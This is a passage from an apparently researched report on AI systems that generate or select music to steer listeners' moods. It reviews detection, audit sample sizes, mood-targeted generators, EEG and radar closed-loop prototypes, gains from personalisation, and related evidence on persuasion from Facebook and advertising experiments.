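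Ordinary changes to the audio can also make AI-music detectors fail. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (2026) reports that speeding a track up or slowing it down drastically reduces detectors' accuracy, though the paper's own model mostly withstands these changes. This could matter especially for functional music, since a system that slows AI-generated tracks to calm listeners might unintentionally hide the music's origin.

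Published scores can also overstate how well detectors work. *Fusion Segment Transformer* (2026) notes that one popular set of test songs is easy largely because some of the generators left prominent traces. Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026), in *MUSEBENCH*, therefore assembled 361,166 tracks that include compressed, pitch-shifted and deliberately disguised versions, as well as human pieces remixed by AI. Mixtures of human and AI music are especially hard to classify. *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music* (2026) reports modest performance and many false positives in identifying whether the vocals or the accompaniment came from a machine.

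Even a perfect detector of AI-generated music would not show why the music is being played. The same generated lullaby could calm a patient before surgery or keep a gambler at a machine. The detector would also miss a shop that uses slow recordings by human musicians to keep people in the aisles. An observer who timed the music could discover that a store plays nothing above 80 beats a minute, but not whether it does this to increase sales or because the manager likes slow music. Finding that out requires seeing the instructions given to the supplier or the objective in the software.

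### How many listeners an audit needs

If people can't tell whether music affects them, an auditor has to measure the effect by comparing a group that hears the music with one that doesn't. Weaker effects require larger groups.

If people are randomly assigned to two groups of n, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. To meet both conditions, the true effect (d, in standard deviations) must be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 for the false-alarm limit plus 0.84 for the detection rate. Solving for n gives 2 × 2.8² / d², or about 15.7/d² people per group.

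The last column below uses the earlier example, in which customers spend €30 on average with a standard deviation of €30.

| Effect size (d) | Listeners in each group | Listeners in total | Extra spending per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 126 | €15 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 786 | €6 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 3,140 | €3 |
| 0.02 | 39,200 | 78,400 | €0.60 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of people, yet even 60 cents per customer comes to €600,000 from a million customers.

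One shopper could in principle experiment on herself if a friend at the store switched the music at random and kept a record. With two trips a week, she would need more than a year to detect an effect of 0.5, about 30 years for 0.1 and about 750 years for 0.02. Her own bills probably vary less than those of different customers, which would make an effect of a given size in euros easier to detect. If they varied half as much, she would need a quarter of the time, or about seven and a half years for the €3 effect.

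Audits of shops need more people than this, because everyone in a store hears the same music. Suppose 500 people visit each day, and 1% of the variation in their spending comes from things that affect everyone in a store that day, such as the weather or a local football match. The auditor then needs about six times as many people, so detecting an effect of 0.02 takes about 235,000 people, or 470 days of trading, in each group. The Dutch experiment with 140 stores couldn't rule out a rise in sales of 3% or 4%, which in this example is an effect of only 0.03 or 0.04.

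Effects are easier to test through headphones and apps, because the operator can give each listener different music. A streaming service with 10 million users could test for an effect of 0.02 standard deviations on fewer than 1% of them, and it already records what they do next. An outside auditor who paid volunteers €10 each would spend €1,260 to look for an effect of 0.5 standard deviations, but €784,000 to look for one of 0.02. Fake accounts are cheaper and can show what the service plays to different kinds of user, but they can't show how the music affects people's moods or spending.

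The operator, or an auditor with the operator's data, can therefore detect weak steering, but no single listener can. The auditor would need to know which music the operator assigned at random, as well as what people heard and did. Otherwise, if an app plays calm music to tense people, the music could appear to be making them tense.

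## Can AI systems now make music to a target mood?

AI systems can make music that listeners recognise as calm or energetic, but they are worse at making it sound pleasant or unpleasant on request. There is less evidence about how the music makes people feel. A few prototypes measure a listener's brain activity, heartbeat or breathing and adjust the music in response. Their makers' published tests don't show that these prototypes change anyone's mood more than silence would.

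### From a target to a piece of music

A complete system estimates the listener's current mood, picks a target on the valence and arousal scales, translates the target into musical features, and generates the audio. Suppose a nervous airline passenger scores 0.3 for valence and 0.8 for arousal, on scales from 0 to 1. The system might set a target of 0.7 for valence and 0.3 for arousal. It could translate this into 60 beats a minute, a major key, soft strings and only a few notes in each bar, and then compose music with those features.

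Many systems do not choose the target mood themselves. Someone who types "calm" into Suno, for example, sets the target herself. *AI-Based Affective Music Generation Systems* (Dash and Agres, 2023) reviews 56 articles on generating music to a target mood and lists several sources for the target, including a typed word, a picture, a game scene or a sensor reading.

Some programs translate a target mood into music by following rules that people wrote, such as "the higher the arousal, the faster the tempo". Others learn the connection from recordings, or search through many possible chords and melodies for the ones that best fit the target. A programmer can read and change a written rule, but a neural model such as MusicGen, which learned from recordings, has no single line of code that turns "calm" into a slow tempo.

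### Music from written rules

AffectMachine-Pop, a rule-based system built in Singapore, turns a valence value and an arousal value into a continuous stream of instrumental pop in the style of the 1960s and 1970s (Agres, Dash and colleagues, *AffectMachine-Pop*, 2025). It plays percussion, bass, electric guitar, violins and French horn.

Arousal sets the tempo, from 36 to 130 beats a minute. Higher arousal also brings more notes, busier drums and a harder attack on each note, which makes the tone brighter. Valence mainly affects the harmony. For each bar, the program looks up which chords could come next and how likely each is at that level of valence. The guitar chords also tend to rise in pitch with valence. The team's musicians set the chords and probabilities by hand.

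In a test of the system, 24 people rated 39 excerpts of about half a minute each, made at 13 combinations of valence and arousal. The settings accounted for 93% of the variation in average valence ratings and 86% of the variation in average arousal ratings. Those are very good results, but listeners disagree, so one person's rating would be much harder to predict than the average.

Music meant to be both pleasant and calm sounded only moderately pleasant, probably because a slow tempo makes music seem a little sad. This is a weakness for functional music, since relaxation products aim for that combination. Agres and colleagues also asked listeners only what emotion they perceived in the music, not what they felt. The retro style is meant to suit middle-aged and older adults, but the listeners were 23 years old on average.

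### Music from a typed request

Neural text-to-music models can produce far more styles than AffectMachine-Pop, but they follow a requested mood less exactly. *AImoclips* (Go, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested six of them, including Suno v4.5 and Udio, by asking each for instrumental music to match a single mood word, such as "happy", "angry", "gloomy" or "calm". 111 Korean speakers rated 991 ten-second clips for the pleasantness and arousal that the music conveyed.

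The systems conveyed arousal better than valence. Ratings clearly separated energetic clips from quiet ones, but ratings of calm and gloomy clips overlapped. Suno and Udio also made music that sounded more pleasant than the target mood, so a lot of the music meant to sound angry or frightened got ratings similar to those of their happy music. This may not matter to a shop, which wants pleasant music anyway, but it would matter to someone making a horror film.

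Clips from all six models scored closer to the middle of the scales than the words did. Go and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble expressing strong emotions. But some of the gap may come from the ratings. People tend to avoid the ends of a rating scale, as Agres and colleagues point out about their own results, and the scores for the words came from an existing dictionary, so different people rated the words and the music. A longer request might also have worked better than a single word.

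### Control, delay and sound quality

Until recently, most neural models were too slow to respond to a listener. According to *DEMON* (Fosdick, 2026), the largest version of MusicGen needed 41.3 seconds on a data-centre chip to make 30 seconds of audio, so it couldn't keep up a continuous stream.

*Live Music Models* (2025), by Google DeepMind's Lyria Team, introduced a faster model called Magenta RealTime. It generates two seconds of music at a time, based on the previous ten seconds and the latest instructions. New instructions take effect only when the next two-second chunk begins, and in practice the delay was about three seconds. In June 2026 Magenta, the Google team that develops the model, released a second version that generates music in steps of 40 milliseconds and responds in about a fifth of a second on a MacBook.

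AffectMachine-Pop chooses new chords once a bar, and at its slowest tempo a four-beat bar lasts nearly seven seconds. It starts a new drum pattern only every eight bars, which can take almost a minute.

| System | Mood controls | Delay before a change |
|---|---|---|
| AffectMachine-Pop | Numbers for valence and arousal | 2 to 7 seconds for chords, 15 to 53 seconds for drum patterns |
| MusicGen (largest version) | A text description or a melody | 41 seconds for a 30-second clip |
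| Magenta RealTime | Text or audio examples | About 3 seconds |
| Magenta RealTime 2 | Text, audio examples, individual notes, drums off | About 0.2 seconds |
| Lyria RealTime | Text, tempo, brightness, density, key, instruments | At least 2 seconds, and a new connection for tempo |

Lyria RealTime, a more powerful Google model that runs over the internet, has the widest set of musical controls but can't change tempo while playing. *MazzikaAI* (2026) describes a program that uses Lyria to accompany Arabic music and gets round this limit by closing the connection and opening another at the new tempo. This is awkward for a system meant to calm people, because slowing the tempo is one of the main ways to lower arousal, and a gradual slowdown would require many reconnections.

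Another option is to change the text description gradually. The Lyria Team had Magenta RealTime move from one description to another over 60 seconds, for 128 pairs of descriptions. According to an automatic measure, the music stayed close to the intended blend throughout. A system could presumably move from "lively" to "calm" this way.

Developers usually compare sound quality with automatic scores. One score measures how much generated audio differs statistically from real music, so lower is better. Magenta RealTime scored 72, Stable Audio Open 97 and MusicGen 190. Stable Audio Open followed text descriptions more closely. None of these studies compared AffectMachine-Pop's sound with that of a neural model, but it is limited to one style and five virtual instruments.

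A system for changing moods probably doesn't need to respond within a fraction of a second, as musicians need, because estimating someone's mood from brain signals typically takes several seconds of data and moods change over minutes. Running on cheap hardware may matter more than speed. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) describes software that runs an open music model on ordinary processors and single-board computers, so a shop or an app may not need a data centre.

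### The MIT Media Lab experiment

Unlike most studies, *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri, 2026) asked people what they felt as well as what they heard. Suno and a human composer each made one calm and one upbeat instrumental piece from the same written instructions. In September 2024, 152 people listened online to all four pieces, each one minute long.

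The researchers randomly assigned people to see correct labels, false labels that swapped "AI" and "human", or no labels. After each piece, listeners rated how strongly they felt emotions such as "relaxed, peaceful" or "energetic, lively". They also said which piece in each pair they preferred and which conveyed the target mood better.

People judged the human piece more effective 58.9% of the time and the AI piece 33.9% of the time, but they preferred the AI piece 51.2% of the time and the human piece 43.1%. In the remaining cases, people chose neither or gave no clear answer. The labels affected which piece people preferred, but had no clear effect on which they judged more effective.

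Much of the human advantage came from the upbeat music. Among people who saw no labels, 51% judged Suno's calm piece more effective than the human one, but only 11.8% said the same of its upbeat piece. The human upbeat piece also made people feel more energetic than Suno's did, both without labels and with correct ones. The calm pieces made people feel about equally relaxed.

Only 13.7% of listeners who saw no labels correctly identified the calm pieces as human or AI. About 80% took the human piece for AI, and 76% took Suno's piece for human. Guessing would have put both figures at roughly 50%, so people heard a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. They did better with the upbeat pieces, which 56.9% identified correctly.

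Which piece people preferred was a poor guide to which one conveyed the mood better. Of the 20 people who heard the pieces without labels and preferred Suno's upbeat one, 13 said the human-made piece conveyed the mood better. A system that learned only from likes could therefore drift away from its target mood.

Everyone also filled in an anxiety questionnaire before and after listening. Scores fell for 74 people, rose for 50 and stayed the same for 28. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in 25. But the study had no comparison group without music, so people may have relaxed because they got used to the survey. Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri treat this result as exploratory.

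The main weakness is the small number of pieces. Adding listeners makes the comparison between two particular recordings more precise, but it can't show whether Suno's music is less effective in general. The researchers used Suno's first attempt at each piece, whereas a real user might generate ten and keep the best. The human pieces came from Myndstream, a wellness music company where Ray Chaudhuri works, and its head of music wrote the instructions. Suno has released newer models since September 2024.

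### Newer comparisons

*A study on the emotional accuracy of generative AI music* (Qi, Song and Yu, 2026) found a similar result with a larger set of music. The researchers compared 16 pieces by Suno with 16 by human composers, asking 283 students without formal musical training to identify the emotion in each piece.

| Intended emotion | How much more often students recognised it in human music |
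|---|---|
| Rage | 25.4 percentage points |
| Ecstasy | 21.5 percentage points |
| Terror | 17.0 percentage points |
| Grief | 4.2 percentage points (not statistically significant) |

Suno again came closest to human composers in the quieter mood. This doesn't necessarily contradict Go and colleagues' finding that AI models conveyed energetic moods better than quiet ones, because they compared the clips with dictionary scores for words, not with human music. Strong, energetic emotions may be easier for both AI models and human composers to express, but human composers may have a larger lead there.

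Human-composed music doesn't do better in every comparison. In *Emotional impact of AI-generated vs. human-composed music in audiovisual media*, Fišer, Martín-Pascual and Andreu-Sánchez (2025) showed 88 viewers videos with different soundtracks. The viewers' pupils widened more with AI-generated music than with human-composed music, which can be a sign of arousal, and in some conditions they also reported higher arousal. The pleasantness of their feelings didn't differ significantly.

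He and Sun (2026), in *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, reviewed 18 listener studies, including these two. They note that when the AI and human pieces are different compositions, any difference in response could come from the melody, the recording quality or how familiar the style is. In one of the studies, 101 people who listened to Japanese pop had trouble telling which songs were AI-generated but judged the human ones more emotionally intense.

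In *Wearable Music2Emotion* (2025), participants rated their own feelings after listening to AI-generated music. The paper reports that most types of music produced the intended feeling in a high proportion of cases, but that pleasant, calm states were the hardest to evoke. These states are also hard to evoke with standard sets of emotional pictures and sounds, so the AI generator may not be the cause, and human composers may face the same difficulty.

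### MindMelody, a closed loop step by step

MindMelody, a prototype from South China University of Technology, does all four jobs and then measures the listener again. It uses electroencephalography (EEG), in which electrodes on the scalp pick up electrical activity from the brain. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MindMelody*, describe the loop:

1. A neural network converts a stretch of EEG into an estimate of the listener's valence and arousal, and of how both have been changing.
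2. A language model looks up advice in a collection of about 1,000 entries on music therapy and the psychology of music. It then writes a plan with a tempo, instruments, a density and a loudness for each section.
3. A controller passes the plan and the estimated emotions to a version of MusicGen, which generates ten seconds of audio.
4. The listener hears the music, and the system records new EEG.
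5. The system compares the new estimate with the target and sets a goal for the next round.

The last step usually covers only part of the gap between the listener's current state and the target. If the listener's arousal is 0.7 and the target is 0.3, a system with a step size of one half aims for 0.5 in the next round. If arousal then falls to 0.6, it aims for 0.45. Smaller steps avoid sudden changes in the music, but the listener takes longer to reach the target.

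The system depends on its initial estimate of a person's emotions. Zhang and colleagues trained and tested their network on EEG from 32 people who had watched music videos and rated their emotions. For people whose data was not used in training, the network was 76.8% accurate on valence and 72.4% on arousal. On a stricter measure of how closely its estimates matched people's ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement, it scored only 0.43 for valence and 0.39 for arousal.

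In a pilot test, each participant tried four kinds of music in random order without knowing which was which. The table shows three of the four kinds. Helpfulness and naturalness are ratings out of 5.

| Music | Rise in estimated valence | Distance from target arousal | Helpfulness | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindMelody | 0.22 | 0.14 | 4.18 | 4.12 |
| Playlist chosen by a person | 0.18 | 0.17 | 4.01 | 4.34 |
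| Music from a text description only | 0.10 | 0.27 | 3.68 | 3.89 |

MindMelody did slightly better than the playlist on every measure except naturalness. But Zhang and colleagues don't report how many people took part, so readers can't tell whether the differences are due to chance. No participants sat in silence for comparison, so it is also unclear how much of the rise in valence would have happened without music.

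The mood measurements are also circular, because MindMelody used EEG both to steer the music and to judge whether the listener's mood had improved. If the decoder misclassifies some other change in the EEG signal as happiness, the system will steer towards that change and record it as an improvement. The helpfulness ratings don't have this problem, but a person can find music helpful without being any happier. Zhang and colleagues say the pilot isn't evidence of a therapeutic effect.

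### Measuring a listener without contact

BREATH, a prototype from the electronics company Xiaomi, uses radar to detect the small movements that heartbeats and breathing make. It doesn't need electrodes or anything else worn on the body, which few people would accept in a supermarket, so people might not know that it is measuring them.

In *BREATH*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) give a language model a person's heart and breathing rates, the time of day and the temperature. In one example, the model interprets a heart rate of 87 at 11:10 p.m. as a sign that someone is slightly alert before bed. It then picks a tempo, a style, instruments and one of five traditional Chinese modes, and a second model generates the audio.

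In the published trials, the music often matched the listener's state instead of changing it. Slow breathing and a low heart rate produced a calm melody on the erhu, a two-stringed fiddle, while faster breathing produced faster, more percussive music. That may suit a performer, but it would probably make a tense person more tense, if it had any effect. A system meant to calm people needs a target separate from their current state, so that fast breathing leads to slower music.

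In the only numerical test, a classifier recognised the requested mode in 87% of pieces when the generator had a special input for mode, and in 43% when the request was only in the text. Otherwise, Wang and colleagues relied on case studies and on comments from two researchers, a composer and several other users. They didn't measure anyone's mood or include a control group.

Radar also becomes less accurate when people move. Wang and colleagues cite earlier systems with errors of about 11% to 13% during movement, or roughly 10 beats a minute at a heart rate of 80. Even a perfect heart-rate reading would mostly indicate arousal, not whether a customer is enjoying the visit.

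### When the sensor fails to detect the emotion

The clearest warning about these systems comes from a null result in *A Minimalist Brain–Computer Musical Interface for Real-Time Emotion-Driven Sonification* (Monroy-D'Croz, Ramirez-Melendez and Cespedes-Guevara, 2026). The researchers tried to estimate mood from two sensors on the forehead, relying on a theory that pleasant emotions make the left front of the brain relatively more active than the right. Their program turned the signal into music, with brighter modes for more pleasant emotions and tempos of about 100 to 200 beats a minute depending on arousal.

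Each of 22 volunteers did 16 trials, trying to feel happy in half and sad in the other half, for example by recalling a success or a loss. They listened for 30 seconds at a time to music generated from their own brain signals. If the system worked, its mood estimate should have been higher in the happy trials.

Whether people were trying to feel happy or sad explained only 0.4% of the variation in the signal. Musicians had higher estimates than other people whichever emotion they were trying to feel, which suggests that the signal partly reflected something other than emotion. Monroy-D'Croz and colleagues say that their data do not support a claim of successful emotion decoding.

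The volunteers may still have felt happy or sad. The researchers didn't ask them after each trial, so the experiment can't separate a failure to feel the emotion from a failure to detect it. They also left only 14 seconds of silence between trials, although recovering from an emotion can take two minutes or more.

The design has another problem that affects closed loops in general. Brain signals changed the music, and the music could change the brain signals, so a shift in either has two possible causes. MindMelody's pilot lacked two controls that Monroy-D'Croz and colleagues recommend. In the first, some participants hear music generated from another person's brain activity. If their moods improved just as much, the music would be working without feedback from their own brains. In the second, participants hear no music.

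EEG may still be able to detect moods despite this result. MindMelody used a more complex decoder trained on people watching videos, and videos may produce stronger emotions than people can create on demand. But an app would more realistically use a cheap headband with a few sensors, and two measuring points weren't enough in this experiment.

Some closed-loop systems are for performers, not audiences. *Go witheFlow* (Dervakos, Kantarelis and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that changes a musician's sound effects according to brain and heart signals. The musician can write the rules and weaken or reverse them with a foot pedal, a kind of control that shoppers don't have over the music in a store. The musicians who tried the system generally liked it, but its makers haven't yet tested it quantitatively.

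### What companies offer

Commercial systems tend to measure much less about a person than the prototypes do. The table gives what their makers say.

| System | Status | What it measures | What it adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonada | Product for shops | Till data, number of people, weather, time of day | AI-generated background music |
| Entuned | Product for shops | Length of stay, share who buy, basket size | Musical features of a continuous stream |
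| Suno | Product for individuals | Nothing about the listener's body | A song made from a typed request |
| Lyria RealTime | Service for developers | Nothing about the listener's body | Tempo, brightness, density, key and instruments |
| Magenta RealTime 2 | Free download | Nothing about the listener's body | Style, notes and drums |
| MindMelody | Prototype | Brain activity | Tempo, loudness, density and instruments |
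| BREATH | Prototype | Heart and breathing rates | Tempo, style, instruments and mode |

The two shop products, Tonada and Entuned, do not claim to detect an individual's mood. They measure what customers do, and a shop can use that to choose music without knowing how anyone feels. Even if such a system learned to raise sales, that would not show that it can make people calm.

Focus tracks such as Brain.fm's, with their built-in flutter, don't need a sensor either. A listener can choose one for a purpose, but the track doesn't respond to her.

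A prototype doesn't show that a company sells a product, and neither does a patent, since companies can patent methods they never use. But music generators are already available. Google designed Magenta RealTime 2 for musicians, and anyone with a suitable MacBook can run it. To use it to calm people, a developer would still have to add a sensor, a way to estimate mood and a rule for changing the music.

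## What changes when a system learns what works on each listener?

A system that learns from each listener could, in principle, influence people with music that has no effect on average, by playing each person the tracks that work on them. But finding those tracks takes a great deal of listening. Companies and researchers have tried tailoring and optimising adverts, political arguments and music recommendations, and most of the gains have been small.

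### How the loop works

An optimiser repeats the same five steps. Take a relaxation app whose objective is for the listener to report feeling calm:

1. It observes the context, such as the time of day and whether she skipped the last track.
2. It generates several variants, perhaps at different tempos, or with and without a piano.
3. It plays one of them.
4. It records the outcome, in this case her rating of how calm she feels.
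5. It updates its estimate of how well that variant works on her, and starts again.

The third step involves a trade-off. The variant with the best record is probably the best choice for tonight, but the system learns more from one it has hardly tried. A typical optimiser plays the variant that seems best most of the time and occasionally tries another, so it sometimes experiments on the listener.

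A fixed playlist only does the third step. A recommender can do all five, but it can only choose among existing tracks. That still leaves plenty of choice, since Spotify alone has over 100 million songs, according to *Enhancing Music Recommendation with User Mood Input* (2026).

A generator's main advantage is therefore that it can change one feature of a track at a time. To find out whether a slower tempo calms someone, it can slow a track down without changing anything else, whereas a recommender has to compare recordings that also differ in melody, instruments and other features.

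A system can also personalise music without measuring the music's effect on the listener. *PAG-Agent* (2026) describes a program that turns someone's favourite songs, age, occupation and personality type into instructions for a music generator, to produce an album fitted to them.

### What the best of 100 tracks is worth

The numbers in this example are assumed. Suppose a system has many variants of a track, and each calms some people and irritates others, so that none has any effect on average. For any one listener, the variants' effects follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, in the same units as d. An ordinary experiment would find no average effect, much as gains and losses cancelled out in the Kämpfe meta-analysis.

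If the system knew exactly how each variant affected this listener, it could pick the best one. The best of 10 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.51 above it. Multiplying by 0.2 gives gains of 0.31 and 0.50. A system with perfect knowledge of one listener could therefore produce a medium-sized effect using variants that have no effect on average. Each additional variant adds less, and the best of 10,000 would give a gain of only 0.77.

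In practice the system has to estimate each effect from noisy outcomes, because how calm a listener feels also depends on her day at work and how much coffee she has had. Suppose this noise has a standard deviation of 1, five times the spread of 0.2 between variants. After n trials of each variant, the expected gain is the gain with perfect knowledge multiplied by √(0.04 / (0.04 + 1/n)), where 0.04 is the spread squared. The multiplier is 0.20 after one trial of each variant and 0.71 after 25.

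| Variants | Trials of each | Listening time, at three minutes a track | Expected gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Perfect knowledge | – | 0.31 |
| 10 | 25 | 12.5 hours | 0.22 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 hours | 0.16 |
| 100 | Perfect knowledge | – | 0.50 |
| 100 | 25 | 125 hours | 0.35 |
| 100 | 1 | 5 hours | 0.10 |

Generating endless variants helps a system little if it can't test them. With five hours of listening, the system does better by testing 10 variants ten times each than by testing 100 variants once, because after a single trial the apparent winner is usually a track that the listener happened to hear on a good day.

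A well-designed optimiser would need less time than the times in the table, because it would drop poor variants early instead of testing all of them equally. But the listener does not benefit from the testing itself, because the average variant has no effect on her.

Tailoring music is also harder in shops, because everyone hears the same track. If 25 shoppers respond independently, their responses largely cancel out, and the spread between variants falls from 0.2 to 0.04. Even with perfect knowledge of all 25, choosing the best of 100 variants would gain only 0.10, and the shoppers would be different an hour later. Tailoring to individuals is mainly possible through headphones and apps.

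### Learning from similar listeners

A service with many users can avoid most of this testing by pooling what it learns from them. The oldest method, collaborative filtering, recommends what people with similar listening histories enjoyed.

Suppose half the variance in a listener's responses is common to a group of 10,000 similar people, and each of them hears ten tracks. That gives 1,000 trials of each of the 100 variants, enough to estimate the common part almost exactly. Picking the group's best variant then gives each member a gain of about 0.35 after half an hour of listening. A listener on her own would need 125 hours to get the same gain. If only a tenth of the variance is common to the group, the gain falls to about 0.14.

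Simulated listeners could make it even easier to learn what works on each person. *MusicTwins* (2026) describes a model trained on a person's writings to respond to music as that person would. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) used the records of 2.5 million users of a Chinese-language platform to build a simulator that predicts whether someone will like, share or comment on an item. Researchers can train other models against this simulator. A system could try a million tracks on a simulated listener overnight, but it would tend to choose the tracks that the simulator overrates.

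Boredom limits the gains too, because a track may lose its effect on someone who hears it every day, as Mozart's music partly did in Sun's experiment. Old trials also become less useful as tastes and catalogues change. *Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026) uses ten years of records from a music and podcast service, in which new listeners and new items arrived every month.

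The variants may also be too alike. If a listener's responses to 100 versions of a lullaby have a correlation of 0.75 with one another, the perfect-knowledge gain halves, from 0.50 to 0.25. Optimising can make the variants even more alike. In *SMART*, Jonason, Casini and Sturm (2025) trained a piano music generator to score higher on a model that predicts aesthetic ratings. Fourteen listeners rated the new music higher on average, but training the generator too hard sharply reduced the variety of its output.

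### Music services that already optimise

Streaming services already run most of this loop with existing tracks. According to the *Sona Technical Report* (2026), Yandex Music's recommender starts playing without the user choosing an artist, genre or mood, and it learns from records of what people did with earlier tracks.

Recent improvements to such systems have had small effects. *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation* (2026) reports that a better ranking model raised minutes played by 0.50% and cut skips by 0.61% in a two-week test with millions of Spotify users. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) reports that a new recommender raised the number of people who listened for at least seven minutes a day by 1.41%. Neither test measured how listeners felt. Both compared a new recommender with a good older one, so they don't show how much personalisation as a whole increases listening.

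LUCID, a Toronto company, has tried using listeners' mood as the objective for recommending music. Its apps play music to older people, many of them with dementia, and to consumers who want to concentrate, relax or sleep. In *Affective Music Recommendation*, Chan, Bannister and colleagues (2026) used records from 939 users to train a model that predicts how a listener will respond to the next song. They then trained a recommender to choose, from a catalogue of 6,988 songs, those that raised the predicted valence and arousal.

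The recommender beat an imitation of LUCID's old selection method, but only in the prediction model's estimates. Chan and colleagues avoided live experiments on ethical grounds, because someone with dementia may be unable to skip a song or say that it upsets them. The mood data are also sparse. Users reported their mood at most twice per session, and the records include only 5,319 end-of-session reports.

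The system's objective is a weighted sum of predicted listening, ratings, valence and arousal, with weights from −1 to 1. The same software could therefore look for calming songs if the weight on arousal were negative, or for songs that make people feel worse if the weight on valence were negative.

### Has anyone trained a music generator on listeners' behaviour?

Systems that learn what works on each listener have been tried only on a very small scale, though the idea is several years old. *Deep Learning Techniques for Music Generation*, a 2017 survey, suggested that a generator could treat it as negative feedback when someone quickly stops listening.

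In the largest experiment, Google DeepMind's researchers gave users of MusicLM, an earlier generator, two 20-second clips for each request and let them award a trophy to one (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, *MusicRL*, 2024). The researchers collected 300,000 of these choices, trained a second model to predict them, and then trained the generator to score well with that model. Excluding ties, human raters preferred the retrained generator's music 74% of the time.

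That system learned what users like as a group, not what each person likes. Its prediction model predicted only 60% of choices correctly, and the researchers' preferences also matched users' choices only 60% of the time. Agreement may be this low because people have different tastes or because each person chooses inconsistently. A personalised system could exploit differences in taste but not inconsistency. To separate the two, researchers would have to offer the same person the same pair twice.

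Other projects are collecting more detailed feedback. *Music Arena* (2025) describes a website that records how long people listen to each generated clip before they vote. *TuneJury* (2026) turns human votes into a score that developers can use to improve a generator.

The closest case of training on behaviour is a pilot by Singh, Aryasomayajula and colleagues (2025), in *Improving AI-generated music with user-guided training*. Their system combined users' ratings with how long they listened, and gave higher-scoring songs more weight in retraining. Five people rated songs for the first round, and 50 for the second. The average rating rose from 2.75 out of 5 with the original model to 2.95 and then 3.34, though the last figure comes from only 174 songs. The pilot improved one model for all listeners, and it measured whether people liked the songs, not whether the songs changed anyone's mood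 or behaviour.

Nobody appears to have published a study that trained a music generator on purchases, length of stay or measured mood. Entuned's listing includes no results, and MindMelody adjusts its music without retraining the generator on what worked. The best evidence on the effects of optimising and tailoring therefore comes from other media.

### Facebook's emotion experiment

For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from the news feeds of 689,003 users. Some users saw fewer posts containing positive words, and others saw fewer containing negative words. For each group, Facebook hid a similar number of posts at random from a control group. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014, and the journal later attached Verma's *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014).

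When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand (d = 0.02). Their use of negative words rose by even less (d = 0.001). Hiding negative posts instead led people to use fewer negative words (d = 0.02) and more positive words (d = 0.008).

Facebook had about 155,000 people in each group, roughly four times as many as it takes to detect an effect of 0.02. Few other organisations could have found an effect that small. But the researchers counted words rather than measuring feelings, and someone whose friends seem less cheerful may hold back a happy post without being any less happy. Kramer and colleagues argue that people copying their friends can't be the whole explanation, because hiding posts with one kind of emotion also increased the other kind in people's own posts, but those increases were the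 smallest effects in the study.

The experiment also provides little evidence about tailoring, because Facebook gave everyone in a group the same kind of treatment and didn't learn who responded most.

Facebook counted users' acceptance of its data policy as informed consent. Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote that the company may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the journal's usual rules on research with people.

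### Adverts matched to personality

Three field tests in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) seemed to show that tailored adverts work much better than others. The researchers guessed people's personalities from pages they had liked on Facebook. For example, liking the science fiction series *Stargate* suggested an introvert. In the first two tests, people saw an advert written for their own personality type or for the opposite type. In the third, mostly introverted players saw either a relaxing message or the company's usual one ("Ready? FIRE!").

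| Product | People reached | Purchases or installs | Rate with the matching advert | Rate with the other advert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | 3,129,993 | 390 | 15 per 100,000 | 10 per 100,000 |
| Crossword app | 84,176 | 500 | 661 per 100,000 | 507 per 100,000 |
| Puzzle game | 534,250 | 1,837 | 374 per 100,000 | 324 per 100,000 |

The matching beauty adverts raised purchases by about half, or only five more buyers per 100,000 women. If inclination to buy follows a bell curve, that is a shift of about 0.11 standard deviations. Matching did not change how many women clicked on the adverts.

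The main criticism is that Facebook's tests don't show adverts to random people. *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024) explains that the platform picks who sees each advert partly based on the advert's content. A difference in sales between two adverts may therefore come from who saw them rather than what they said.

In Matz and colleagues' crossword test, the advert written for people with conventional tastes reached 18,210 of them, but the mismatched advert reached only 8,926. Facebook may have picked different kinds of people for each advert. Most of the effect also came from this audience, since people with unconventional tastes didn't respond significantly better to the advert written for them.

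Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since trained a text generator directly on what people click. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta first taught a model which wording attracts more clicks, using pairs of past adverts that differed only in their wording. Meta then trained the generator to write text that the model scored highly. To test it, Meta randomly gave nearly 35,000 advertisers either this generator or one trained to imitate good adverts.

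Over ten weeks, advertisers with the click-trained generator got a 6.7% higher click rate. If 100 people in 10,000 clicked before, about 107 would click now. Jiang and colleagues randomised advertisers rather than viewers, which avoids much of the problem with the personality tests. They would have preferred to train on purchases, but these were too rare to give a clear signal. Developers of music systems could also be tempted to optimise whatever is easiest to count.

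### Arguments tailored by chatbots

Experiments on persuasion by chatbots have had mixed results on whether tailoring helps. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) tested 1,788 people in all and found that messages ChatGPT had tailored to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than untailored messages did.

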